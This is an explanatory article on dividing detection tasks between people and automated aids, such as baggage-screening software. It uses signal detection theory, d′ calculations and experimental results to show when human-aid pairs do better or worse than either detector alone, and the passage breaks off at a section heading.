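# Dividing detection tasks between people and automated aids in safety-critical systems

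## What it means to divide a detection task

A detection task is the job of deciding, case by case, whether something that matters is present. Radiologists look for tumours in breast X-rays, airport screeners look for bombs in images of bags, and drivers look for pedestrians on the road at night. Engineers call the thing being looked for the signal. Signals in these tasks tend to be rare or hard to see, and missing one can lead to deaths. Many organisations therefore add an automated aid, a system that judges the same cases as the person and gives an alarm, a mark or a score.

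Adding a second detector can make detection worse, even though it provides more information, because someone has to combine the two judgements and may combine them badly. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) showed mathematically that a person working with a good aid can detect less well than the aid would alone, and that a good human detector can do worse with a weak aid than without it.

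### One bag, two detectors

At an airport checkpoint, software examines the X-ray image of a cabin bag and draws a red frame around any material that could be explosive. A screener looks at the same image and, at many airports, has 15 seconds to pass the bag or hold it. The screener may see nothing wrong with an item the software has framed, such as a laptop. Countries differ on who decides in such cases, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2019), the newsletter of a Swiss centre for aviation security research. In some, the screener may clear the alarm on screen, while in others every bag with an alarm goes to a secondary search, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosive.

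Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested the practice of letting the screener decide. They gave 100 professional screeners a simulated shift in which every bomb, gun and knife was inside an electronic device such as a notebook computer. One group worked unaided and saw the devices in separate trays. A second group also saw the devices in trays, but with red frames from a simulated explosives detector. A third group had the frames but saw the devices inside packed bags, where bombs are harder to make out. X-ray experts placed the frames by hand to give the detector the accuracy the researchers wanted. It marked 12 of the 16 bombs and wrongly marked 34 of the 368 images without a bomb. The screeners knew its error rates and had practised with it.

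With devices in trays, the aided screeners found more bombs than the unaided ones. But they cleared 42% of the images in which a frame marked a real bomb, and the group with packed bags cleared 54%. Both groups also missed most of the bombs that the aid had not marked, 60% in trays and 82% in bags. Together, these averages mean that screener and aid found a little over half of the bombs in trays and about 39% of those in bags, while the aid alone found 75%.

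The airport shouldn't necessarily let the machine decide, because the screeners with packed bags also cleared 92% of the false alarms, and every harmless bag that escapes a search saves time. Hit rates can't show whether a pair that finds fewer bombs and stops fewer harmless bags is a worse detector than the machine, or an equally good one that requires more evidence before it holds a bag.

### Outcomes, evidence and the cutoff

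Signal detection theory, which engineers and mathematicians developed in the 1940s, can. It starts from the four ways in which a yes-or-no judgement can turn out. For the aid in the baggage experiment the counts were these:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb in the image (16) | 12 hits | 4 misses |
| No bomb in the image (368) | 34 false alarms | 334 correct rejections |

Two rates summarize the table. The hit rate is the share of real signals that the detector reports, here 12/16, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it reports, here 34/368, or 9.2%.

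Signal detection theory assumes that each case gives the detector some amount of evidence for a signal, and that this amount varies from case to case (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017, *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*). Cases with a signal yield more evidence on average, but unless the task is trivially easy, the two distributions overlap, so some harmless bags look more suspicious than some bags with bombs. The detector therefore sets a cutoff, which is the amount of evidence it requires before it reports a signal. Harmless cases above the cutoff become false alarms, and signals below it become misses.

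How well the detector tells the two kinds of case apart depends on how far apart the distributions lie. If both are normal (bell-shaped) with the same spread, the distance between their means, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For the aid, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.092) is −1.33, so d′ is 2.0. The formula only adds up two distances. A hit rate of 75% places the cutoff 0.67 standard deviations below the mean for bombs, and a false-alarm rate of 9.2% places it 1.33 above the mean for harmless images. A d′ of 0 amounts to guessing, and Bartlett and McCarley treat 5 as nearly perfect.

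Now keep the aid's discrimination at 2.0 and move only the cutoff:

| Cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| As in the experiment | 75% | 9.2% | 2.0 |
| Laxer | 90% | 23.6% | 2.0 |

The laxer setting misses one bomb in ten instead of one in four, but it produces more than twice as many false alarms. No setting is better than another at telling bombs from laptops. Different cutoffs may also explain the spread among real machines. Huegli and colleagues give hit rates of 75 to 90% and false-alarm rates of 6 to 20% for explosives detectors of the current European standard. The ranges alone don't show which hit rate goes with which false-alarm rate. If the low figures belong together and the high ones do too, d′ is 2.2 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end, and the machines differ mainly in their cutoffs.

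The same calculation can be applied to the screeners with packed bags. They reported about 39% of the bombs and, as roughly estimated from the published averages, 3.5% of the harmless bags, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. An aid with a d′ of 2.0 and the same false-alarm rate would have found about 57% of the bombs. So the screener and aid together were stricter than the aid alone and also worse at telling bombs from harmless bags. The comparison is a little unfair to the screeners, because they were also looking for guns and knives and some of their false alarms must have been for those, but this probably does not explain the whole gap.

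Such comparisons are possible because d′ applies to a person, a machine or the two together, an advantage that Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) single out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*. Any shared arrangement can therefore be judged against a simple benchmark, the d′ of the person or the aid working alone, whichever is higher.

### Why most alarms are false

The experiment had a bomb in 4.2% of its images, and in most detection tasks signals are rarer than that. If one bag in 1,000 held a bomb, which is still far more than any airport sees, the same aid would catch 75 of the 100 bombs in 100,000 bags. It would also raise an alarm on 9.2% of the 99,900 harmless bags, or about 9,230 of them. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real signals, would then be 75 in 9,305, or 0.8%, compared with 26% in the experiment at the same hit and false-alarm rates.

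Even a better aid, with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% (d′ = 4.65), would raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so ten in every eleven alarms would still be false. A stricter cutoff helps the original aid little. At the 50% setting, its positive predictive value rises only to about 2%, and it misses half of the bombs. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point about cars. Because collisions are so rare, most warnings will be false even if the system has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate.

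The alarm is still useful, because a bag that sets it off is about eight times as likely to hold a bomb as a bag picked at random. Bags that don't set it off are safer than average, and roughly one in 3,600 of them holds a bomb. But screeners who learn from experience will find that the alarm is nearly always right when it stays off and nearly always wrong when it sounds, so they have little reason to look closely in either case. To keep screeners in practice and test them, airports project stored images of weapons and bombs onto pictures of real bags. Together with covert tests, this raises the share of bags with a target to between 2 and 4%.

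Where the cutoff ought to lie depends on rarity and on cost. In the rule that Meyer and Kuchar use, a detector should report a signal when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a signal as from a harmless case, with

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where p is the share of cases that hold a signal and correct decisions cost nothing. At one signal in 1,000 the first factor is 999. To justify a cutoff midway between the two distributions, where β is 1, a miss must therefore cost 999 times as much as a false alarm. With bombs on aircraft it plausibly costs a good deal more. Even so, false alarms are not cheap in bulk. A committee of the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, reported an official estimate that each percentage point on the false-alarm rate for checked bags costs the US government millions of dollars a year, mostly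 in staff time.

### Ways to divide the task

An organisation with both a person and an aid can leave either of them out. With the person alone, the screener judges every image without frames. With the aid alone, staff search the bags that set off the software's alarm, and nobody looks at the images first.

When both the person and the aid take part, the most common plan is the advice arrangement, in which the aid assesses each case first and the person sees its output before deciding. The technical literature calls this a tandem structure, and Huegli and colleagues tested it. In an independent reading, the person and the aid each assess the case without access to the other's result, and a fixed rule combines the two results, such as holding any bag that either one flags. A case split assigns each case, or each kind of target, to only one of them.

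A checkpoint divides the task by type of target when it uses software to search for all explosives and leaves guns and knives to the screener. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes newer systems that change this division by automatically marking guns and knives too. It also describes an experiment that tracks screeners' eyes to find out how the marks change their search.

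### Three meanings of "responsible"

Saying that a screener is responsible for detecting bombs can mean that the screener has to look for them, has the power to decide what happens to a bag, or will have to answer for it if a bomb gets through. People easily confuse these meanings, but a division of labour can assign the search, the decision and the accountability separately.

When alarmed bags go straight to secondary search, the screener must still look but cannot clear an alarm. Other procedures let the screener clear it. Alarmed bags are more likely than others to contain a bomb, and another National Academies report describes clearing such a bag as a difficult and emotionally charged decision for which operators need their managers' backing.

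Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role responsibility, the duties that an organisation assigns to an operator, from legal and moral responsibility. They discuss the double bind of an operator who has a role but lacks the authority to fulfil it. They also consider causal contribution, which is how much the person's own judgement, rather than the aid's output, determines what is done. An operator may have full authority to overrule a machine and be fully liable in law, yet hardly ever change the outcome because the machine has largely determined it before the operator looks.

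When Meyer and Kuchar write of giving people part of the responsibility for detections, they mean the power to decide. In their model, the person receives the aid's output and makes the final decision. Their result therefore concerns what happens to the bags and does not settle whom to blame.

### How the question arose

Attempts to divide work between people and machines are usually traced to Fitts (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report that Paul Fitts and nine other psychologists wrote to plan research for American air traffic control. It listed six respects in which people were better than the machines of the day, including improvisation, judgement and inductive reasoning, and five in which machines were better, including speed, computation and routine work.

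Detection could fall in either column of this scheme. The human column begins with the ability to detect faint light or sound, and the report's example is an eye that can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. But the mach​ines' column includes repetitive, routine tasks, and searching thousands of harmless bags for a bomb is one of those. The psychologists recognized this difficulty. They argued that people become bored and inattentive when little happens, and proposed that machines should, as a rule, monitor people rather than the reverse. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, warned in its foreword that readers might dispute this and called for experiments to settle it.

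Read literally, the Fitts list recommends automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. For a detection task, that would mean using the better detector alone. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a simple theory that captures the main regularity in what gets automated. It also reports the objection that the list omits tasks that people and machines do equally well or that neither can do well. Some critics it describes reject the whole comparison, because a machine that takes over part of a job changes what the person does in the rest.

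Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, mathematically modelled a human operator and an alarm as one detection system whose two parts receive partly overlapping, noisy information. They had in mind cockpits, power plants and automated factories, where an alarm alerts the operator, who then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Designers usually set an alarm's cutoff where the alarm performs best by itself. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not produce the best performance from the pair, because the pair's performance depends heavily on how the operator responds to alarms. To choose the best cutoff, a designer has to know something about the operator's workload.

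That still left open how much a pair could gain at best, and how easily it could lose. Meyer and Kuchar addressed both questions for a person who receives yes-or-no alarms, in a 2020 preprint that became a conference paper in 2021. They calculated the best joint result and how much of it remains when the person gives the aid too little or too much weight. The possible gain is often small, especially where one detector is much better than the other, and in those cases a modest error in weighting can make the pair perform worse than the better detector alone. They accept that an aid could also be justified because it might lighten the person's workload or help an operator keep track of the wider situation. But if its designers can show neither better detection nor some other specific benefit, Meyer and Kuchar advise them to think hard before installing it.

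## Measuring both detectors and calculating their best joint result

A designer needs three measurements to work out what a person and an aid could achieve together: the d′ of the person working alone, the d′ of the aid working alone, and the number of cases that both get wrong. With these measurements, the designer can also calculate how badly the person can use the aid before the pair does worse than the better of the two would alone.

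### Testing both on the same cases

A detector's d′ depends on the cases it judges, so the person and the aid have to judge the same ones, each without seeing the other's answer. In the baggage experiment, screeners missed more of the unmarked bombs in packed bags than in trays. If a manufacturer tests its software on trays and an airport tests its screeners on packed bags, the software's lead over the screeners will look bigger than it is.

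The aid's hit rate also depends on the mix of targets in the test, because the aid may find nearly all of one explosive and little of another. Testers can match the mix they expect at work or calculate a separate d′ for each kind of target. Separate values require more test cases, but they may show that the person is better at detecting one kind and the aid another.

Small tests can't establish which detector is better. Suppose an airport tested a real machine on 16 bombs and 368 harmless images, as in the baggage experiment, and got the same counts. The estimated d′ would be 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 2.7. With 200 bombs, the interval would be about 1.7 to 2.3. Signals are so rare at work that testers have to add them, and people tend to report signals more readily when they see more of them. In theory, this change of cutoff doesn't affect d′, but the hit rates from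 the test don't apply to the job.

The testers should also count the cases that both detectors get wrong, separately for signals and for harmless cases. Suppose the person misses 309 of 1,000 signals and the aid misses 159. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 49 signals (0.309 × 0.159 × 1,000). A much larger number means that they tend to miss the same signals, which can happen because some signals are harder than others. Suppose the person misses 15% of the easy half of the signals and 47% of the hard half, while the aid misses 5% and 27%. The overall miss rates are almost unchanged, but both detectors now miss about 67 of the same signals, even if their errors are independent within each half.

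### One cutoff after an alarm, another after silence

A person who sees the aid's output has two things to go on, the case itself and the alarm or its absence. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a case holds a signal once the aid has responded:

odds after an alarm = odds before × h/f

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − h)/(1 − f)

Here h is the aid's hit rate and f is its false-alarm rate. For the baggage aid, an alarm multiplies the odds of a bomb by 8.1 (0.75/0.092), and the absence of an alarm divides them by 3.6.

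The strength of evidence that a detector should require, β, falls as signals become more common. After an alarm, signals are more common. So the person needs less evidence of their own, and after silence they need more:

β after an alarm = β × f/h

β after silence = β × (1 − f)/(1 − h)

β corresponds to a cutoff c on the evidence scale, measured in standard deviations above the midpoint between the two distributions. Evidence at c is e^(c·d′) times as likely to occur with a signal as without one. Setting this ratio equal to β gives c = ln β / d′.

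Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which the person and the aid both have a d′ of 1, signals are as common as harmless cases, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Working alone, the person should use a β of 0.5, which is a cutoff of −0.693. The aid's cutoff is −0.3, so it sounds for 78.8% of signals and 42.1% of harmless cases. After an alarm, the person's β becomes 0.5 × 0.421/0.788, or 0.267, and the cutoff drops to −1.321. After silence, β becomes 0.5 × 0.579/0.212, or 1.37, and the cutoff rises to 0.313. Silence moves the cutoff further than an alarm does because this aid sounds so easily that its alarms are weak evidence of a signal.

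The person alone would find 88% of the signals and wrongly report 58% of the harmless cases. With the aid and the two cutoffs, the hit rate stays at 88%, the false-alarm rate falls to 45%, and d′ rises from 1 to 1.3.

Robinson and Sorkin proposed this account of aided detection in 1985. Psychologists call it the contingent criterion or contingent cutoff model because the person's cutoff depends on the answer the aid has just given. According to Bartlett and McCarley, it has become the usual explanation of how people work with yes-or-no aids. They also caution that a tendency to agree with the aid doesn't prove the model, because a person who sometimes copied the aid's answer would show the same tendency.

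The model makes the joint result easy to calculate. A signal reaches the person either with an alarm or without one, so the pair's hit rate is an average of two hit rates, and its false-alarm rate is an average of the same kind. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), sets out the steps:

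joint hit rate = h × Φ(dH/2 − c₁) + (1 − h) × Φ(dH/2 − c₀)

joint false-alarm rate = f × Φ(−dH/2 − c₁) + (1 − f) × Φ(−dH/2 − c₀)

In these formulas, dH is the person's d′, c₁ and c₀ are the person's cutoffs after an alarm and after silence, and Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. The joint d′ is calculated the same way as for any single detector, as z(joint hit rate) − z(joint false-alarm rate).

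The ideal gap between the two values of ln β depends only on h and f. Rarer signals or more harmful misses shift both cutoffs by the same amount, so the gap does not change. A person can therefore be right to require very strong or very weak evidence overall and still give the aid too little weight.

### The ceiling on joint performance

If the aid passed on its full evidence, for instance as a finely graded score, and the person weighted it perfectly, the best joint d′ would be

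√(dH² + dA²),

where dA is the aid's d′. Meyer and Kuchar take this formula from Pollack and Madans, who published it in 1964. It assumes that the two detectors' evidence is independent, and it works like Pythagoras' theorem. Two detectors with a d′ of 1 reach 1.41 together, while detectors with a d′ of 1 and 2 reach 2.24.

A yes-or-no aid throws most of its evidence away. An alarm that only just crossed the cutoff looks the same to the person as one that the aid could hardly have got wrong. To find the ceiling for such aids, Meyer and Kuchar calculated the person's best cutoffs for many possible settings of the aid's cutoff and kept the highest joint d′ for each pair of detectors. They then fitted a simple formula to the results:

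√(dH² + dA² − 0.3 × dH × dA)

| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best joint d′, computed | Approximation | Aid reports its full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 2.24 |

The approximation explains 99.7% of the variance in the computed values, but it can still misestimate how much the second detector adds, which is what a designer wants to know. This gain is often a small difference between two much larger numbers. For a person with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2, the approximation gives a gain over the aid alone of 0.10, while the computed gain is 0.06.

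The approximation also fails for very unequal detectors. When the person's d′ is less than 0.3 times the aid's, the formula yields a joint d′ below that of the aid alone. With 0.5 and 2, for example, it yields 1.99. The true optimum can't be lower than the aid's d′, because an ideal person can always ignore their own evidence and follow the aid. The shortfall never exceeds about 1% of the aid's d′, but a designer who takes it literally would conclude that even an ideal person makes detection worse. The approximation is good enough for a first look, but a decision should rest on the two-cutoff calculation, which fits in a spreadsheet.

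In the table, the best possible joint performance is higher with scores than with alarms. A person with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2 would together reach 2.12 even if the person gave the two sources equal weight, without knowing which was better. That is more than the best possible use of a yes-or-no alarm would achieve. But these figures are upper limits, and in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments people did about equally well with graded and yes-or-no aids, so replacing alarms with scores may not improve performance in practice.

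### A weak detector with a strong aid

For example, a person might have a d′ of 1 and an aid a d′ of 2. When each works alone, its cutoff is midway between its distributions and β is 1, as it is when signals and harmless cases are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious. β is also 1 when signals are rarer but misses are proportionally more serious, so the example applies to those tasks too.

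The aid alone misses 159 of 1,000 signals, and the person alone misses 309. An alarm multiplies the odds of a signal by 5.3 (0.841/0.159), and silence divides them by the same factor. The person should therefore overrule the aid only when their own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than 5.3 to 1. This puts the ideal cutoffs at −1.67 after an alarm and 1.67 after silence.

People may move their cutoffs by less than that. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 signals when they do. Because the example is symmetrical, each total is also the number of false alarms per 1,000 harmless cases.

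| Share of the ideal shift | Aid's misses that the person catches | Aid's hits that the person cancels | Signals missed in the end | Joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ignores the aid) | 110 | 260 | 309 | 1.00 |
| A quarter | 85 | 151 | 225 | 1.51 |
| Half | 59 | 77 | 177 | 1.86 |
| 70% | 40 | 40 | 159 | 2.00 |
| All of it | 19 | 13 | 152 | 2.06 |
| Always follows the aid | 0 | 0 | 159 | 2.00 |

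(The counts are rounded, so not every row adds up exactly.)

A person who uses the aid perfectly detects 7 more signals per 1,000 than the aid alone. With half the ideal shift, the person detects 18 fewer, and matching the aid takes about 70% of the ideal shift. The aid is right about 841 signals and wrong about 159, so for every miss the person could catch, there are more than five correct alarms they could wrongly cancel. Someone who trusts their own eyes too much will catch many of the aid's misses, and remember catching them, but will cancel even more of its correct alarms.

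An ideal person would overrule this aid in only about 3 cases in 100 and be right in about 60% of those. A person who makes half the ideal shift overrules it in 13 or 14 cases in 100 and is wrong in most of those. Even someone who assumes that the aid is exactly as good as they are makes slightly less than half the ideal shift, and the pair then misses 179 signals.

Shifting too far is much safer here. A person who doubles the ideal shift misses 158 signals, and one who follows the aid every time misses 159. Over-weighting the aid can therefore lose at most the 7 signals that the person might have added.

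The stronger the aid, the less a person can add and the closer they must come to the ideal shift to avoid making the result worse. If the aid has a d′ of 3 and the person still has 1, the aid alone misses 67 signals in 1,000, and adding a person who shifts ideally would prevent less than one of those misses. The person must make about 87% of the ideal shift to match the aid alone, and making only half of it raises the misses to 85. People usually shift too little when an aid is good, and Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found that they fell furthest short with the most reliable aids and the hardest tasks.

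### A good detector with a poor aid

If the person instead has a d′ of 2 and the aid a d′ of 1, the person misses 159 signals in 1,000 alone and 140 with ideal use of the aid. The joint d′ is about 2.16, which is higher than when the aid is the better detector. The pair loses less because only the weaker detector's evidence is reduced to a yes or a no, while the person keeps the better evidence in full. Meyer and Kuchar's approximation does not capture this difference because it treats the person and the aid as interchangeable.

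Ignoring a poor aid does little harm. A person who makes half the ideal shift misses 145 signals, and one who makes no shift misses 159, the same as without the aid. Following the aid too closely is more harmful. Once the shift exceeds about 2.1 times the ideal, the person does worse than without the aid. At three times the ideal, the pair misses 189 signals, and a person who always follows the aid misses 309.

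A shift of twice the ideal would be roughly right for an aid with a d′ of 2. A skilled inspector who believes the aid is as good as they are will therefore shift about this far, miss 157 signals, and lose nearly all the benefit of the aid. If they believe the aid is better than they are, using it does harm.

Equally good detectors don't have this problem. If both have a d′ of 1, each alone misses 309 signals, and ideal use of the aid brings that down to 258:

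| Person's and aid's d′ | Better detector alone | Ideal shift | Half the ideal shift | Twice the ideal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 309 | 258 | 269 | 280 |
| 1 and 2 | 159 | 152 | 177 | 158 |
| 2 and 1 | 159 | 140 | 145 | 155 |

Similar detectors gain most because each often has evidence strong enough to correct the other, which a much weaker detector seldom has. They also lose least, because a person who neglects one is relying on another that is about as good. As long as the person moves the cutoff in the right direction, the pair will have between 258 and 309 misses, however far the cutoff moves.

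### What the calculation assumes

Meyer and Kuchar list six assumptions behind these results:

1. The person's costs and benefits are the same as those of the whole system.
2. The person's costs and benefits don't depend on whether the alarm has sounded.
3. The evidence from signals and from harmless cases follows normal distributions with the same spread, and an alarm doesn't change them.
4. Events are independent over time.
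5. Among signals, and among harmless cases, the person's evidence is uncorrelated with the aid's.
6. The task is to sort cases into two categories.

The fifth is the one most likely to fail in a way that matters. A screener and a machine that look at the same X-ray image will tend to go wrong on the same bags, because a bomb behind a battery is hard for both. The model of Sorkin and Woods already allowed for this. For two detectors with normal evidence and a correlation of ρ, the best joint d′ when the aid reports its full evidence is

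√[(dH² + dA² − 2ρ × dH × dA)/(1 − ρ²)].

With a ρ of 0 this is the Pythagorean formula again. For two detectors with a d′ of 1, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the joint d′ from 1.41 to 1.15. For a person with 1 and an aid with 2 it takes away everything that the person could add:

| Correlation ρ | Signals that both miss, per 1,000 | Best joint d′ (person 1, aid 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 2.24 |
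| 0.25 | 72 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 2.00 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the aid's evidence already includes everything the person knows. An ideal person who saw only the aid's yes or no would never overrule it, provided its cutoff was right for the harm done by misses and false alarms. In general, the person has nothing to add once the correlation reaches dH/dA, so a weak human detector is useful to a strong aid only if their mistakes are quite different. (Beyond that point the formula's result rises again, but only because the ideal person would treat their own suspicions as a reason to doubt the signal.) *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) also defines a threshold of this kind, based on the correlation between the two members' errors.

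The first test should therefore include a count of the signals that both detectors miss. If these two detectors both miss the same 95 signals rather than the same 50, there is almost no point in asking the person to check the aid.

*The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997) tested the effect of correlation when a person and an alarm both watched a system for abnormal states. The person and the alarm received independent, partly independent or dependent information, and the person also did a tracking task. The more dependent the information was, the worse they did together. The alarm's benefits didn't always outweigh its drawbacks, especially in the dependent conditions, which the researchers thought were closer to real life. In a more recent laboratory task with numbers, correlation did harm by lowering the best possible joint result.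 Participants used the aid about as efficiently when its observations were correlated with theirs as when they weren't.

People who don't notice the overlap can lose more than that, because they count the same evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models evidence as separate cues, some of which both the person and the aid have. The person in the model adds the aid's evidence to their own as if none of it were shared. With a d′ of 2 for the person and 1 for the aid, the paper's formulas give 132 misses per 1,000 signals if the two share no cues and the aid reports its full evidence. If the person already has all of the aid's cues, the pair misses 172, compared with 159 for the person alone. The pair does worse than the person alone when the person already has more than about 63% of the aid's cues. In that range, it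 helps to trust the aid less than its accuracy deserves, because the distrust offsets some of the double-counting.

It is hard to say how much the evidence used by a person and an aid overlaps in practice. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap for people recruited online who answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer. The people already had about 7% of the evidence behind the answers of the stronger model, GPT-4o, and about 13% of that behind the answers of a smaller one, Llama-3.1-8b. The overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. None of these are detection tasks, and two detectors that examine the same picture probably share much more. To measure the overlap, testers have to record the person's confidence, the aid's score and the truth for each case. If they also record the person's answer after seeing the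 aid, they can estimate how much weight the person gives it.

When an organisation chooses between aids, the overlap between an aid's evidence and the person's can matter more than the aid's accuracy. For a person with a d′ of 1, an aid with the same d′ whose evidence correlates with the person's at 0.6 raises the best joint d′ to only 1.12. An aid with a d′ of 0.8 and uncorrelated evidence raises it to 1.28. Kong and colleagues conclude that developers should train aids to find what people miss.

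### What only the person knows

The same reasoning can favour keeping a person in the task. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines an aid's value as what it adds to the person's existing knowledge. In its medical example, a clinician contributes bedside observations and context that aren't in the data, while the aid draws on patterns in many past cases. The clinician's information is less likely to duplicate the aid's, and it also improves the clinician's own discrimination. If such information raises the person's d′ in the running example from 1 to 1.5, the ideal pair misses 128 signals in 1,000 instead of 152. The aid alone misses 159.

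If radiologists normally have the patient's history or can talk to the patient, a test that shows them only images will underestimate their performance and make automation look better than it should. The test has to include those other sources of information too.

Sometimes two detectors are far more useful together than separately. Amin and colleagues describe a disease so rare that neither the clinician's evidence nor the aid's is enough alone to justify treatment. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has the disease, and doctors treat when the probability exceeds 10%. If a suspicious finding from either source multiplies the odds by 20, one finding raises the probability to only about 2%, while two independent findings raise it to about 29%. Either detector alone would never change the doctors' decision, so it would have no practical value, whatever its d′.

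### The remaining assumptions

The first two assumptions concern motives. A screener who would face harsher criticism for clearing a marked bag than for missing an unmarked one has a reason to lower the cutoff further after an alarm. This is rational for the screener, but the cutoff that is best for the screener is no longer the one that is best for the airport. A designer should check what people stand to lose in each case before blaming a poor joint result on misplaced trust in the aid.

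The third assumption can fail in two ways. If signals produce a wider spread of evidence than harmless cases do, the same detector will have a different d′ at each cutoff, and comparing a strict person with a lax aid may mislead. Testers can check for this by asking people how sure they are of each answer and calculating the hit and false-alarm rates at several levels of confidence. An alarm may also change how carefully people look. Meyer and Kuchar describe a 1995 experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people and an alerting system together outperformed either alone, but the data also suggested that people's own discrimination depended on whether an alarm had sounded.

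It is reasonable to assume that successive events are independent when screening bags from unconnected passengers, but not when monitoring a power plant, where one fault can set off a string of alarms. After the first real alarm, the next one is more likely to be real than the long-run average, so the person should lower their cutoffs for reporting a fault.

The sixth assumption leaves out much of what aids do in practice. A mark on a breast X-ray or a frame around part of a bag also shows the person where to look. Meyer and Kuchar report an experiment by Murrell, published in 1977, in which people searched 16 lines for one longer than the rest. Some cues indicated only that a longer line might be present, while others marked the group of four lines that supposedly contained it. People benefited only from the cues that gave a location. A model of yes-or-no advice can therefore underestimate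 an aid that points to the right place, because such an aid also makes the search easier.

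## What people do with an aid that detects better than they do

A person whose d′ is well below the aid's should overrule it only when their own evidence is very strong. In most experiments people overrule it far more often than that, and the pair detects less well than the aid would alone. People usually still detect better with the aid than without it, so an organisation that compares only aided and unaided people will think the arrangement is a success.

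### Blue and orange dots

Bartlett and McCarley measured the shortfall in three experiments with 113 people at Flinders University in Australia. Participants saw images made of random blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common, which was hard because the split was only about 52 to 48. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, after practising both. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, and the researchers told the participants so. Its answer appeared before each image, and participants learned after responding whether they had been right.

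If orange counts as the signal, the published averages give participants an estimated d′ of about 2.2 alone and 2.7 with the aid. Participants would have reached 3 by always copying the aid.

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven models of how two detectors might reach a joint answer. The third column below gives the joint d′ that each model predicts for a person with a d′ of 2.2. The last column gives the average gap between each model's predictions for individual participants and their actual results.

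| Model | How the pair decides | Predicted d′ | Predicted minus achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | The person adds the aid's full evidence to their own and weights each by its d′ | 3.7 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | The person gives both equal weight | 3.7 | 0.92 |
| Ideal contingent cutoffs | The person sees a yes or no and shifts the cutoff by the ideal amount | 3.4 | 0.69 |
| Either one is enough | The answer is "orange" if the person or the aid thinks so | 3.2 | 0.46 |
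| Best decides | The better detector decides every case | 3.0 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | The person follows the aid in 93% of disagreements, because it is right 93% of the time | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | A coin toss settles each disagreement | 2.6 | −0.27 |

The participants did clearly worse than the first five models predict and better than the coin flip. Probability matching came closest to their actual performance. Even the crude rule of answering "orange" whenever either detector does would have outperformed both the participants and the aid.

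In two of the experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence. Participants could have followed the aid when the number was high and trusted their own eyes when it was low. But their d′ rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in these experiments and by 0.55 in the one without numbers, so they seem to have ignored the extra information. In the experiment with the 0.58 rise, participants also won five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error, but this made no clear difference.

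### Small shifts or occasional copying

The contingent cutoff model offers one explanation. The participants' average cutoff was −0.54 after the aid answered "orange" and 0.60 after it answered "blue", while the ideal cutoffs were −1.19 and 1.19. The participants shifted their cutoffs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Several earlier studies had found the same tendency, and *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it explains why people use aids poorly.

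The size of the average shift explains only part of the loss. According to the two-cutoff calculation, a person with a d′ of 2.2 who made half the ideal shift on every image would reach about 3.0, the same as the aid alone. The participants averaged 2.7. They may have fallen short because they differed from each other. The first half of the shift raises d′ much more than the second, so a group in which some people ignore the aid and others use it perfectly does worse than a group in which everyone makes half the shift. Individuals may also have been inconsistent from one image to the next.

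Bartlett and McCarley also fitted a model in which people copy the aid in some disagreements and follow their own judgement in the rest. It matched the data as well as the cutoff model did. In the cutoff model, people are more likely to overrule the aid when their own evidence is strong, while in the copying model the strength of their evidence makes no difference. The researchers lean towards the cutoff model because the copying model fits only if people's rates of copying are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which they consider unlikely.

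Which model is right determines whether a person can improve on the aid. They can if they overrule it only when they are sure, but not if they copy it at random, because their hit and false-alarm rates are then averages of the aid's rates and their own unaided rates.

### Knives, faces and lies

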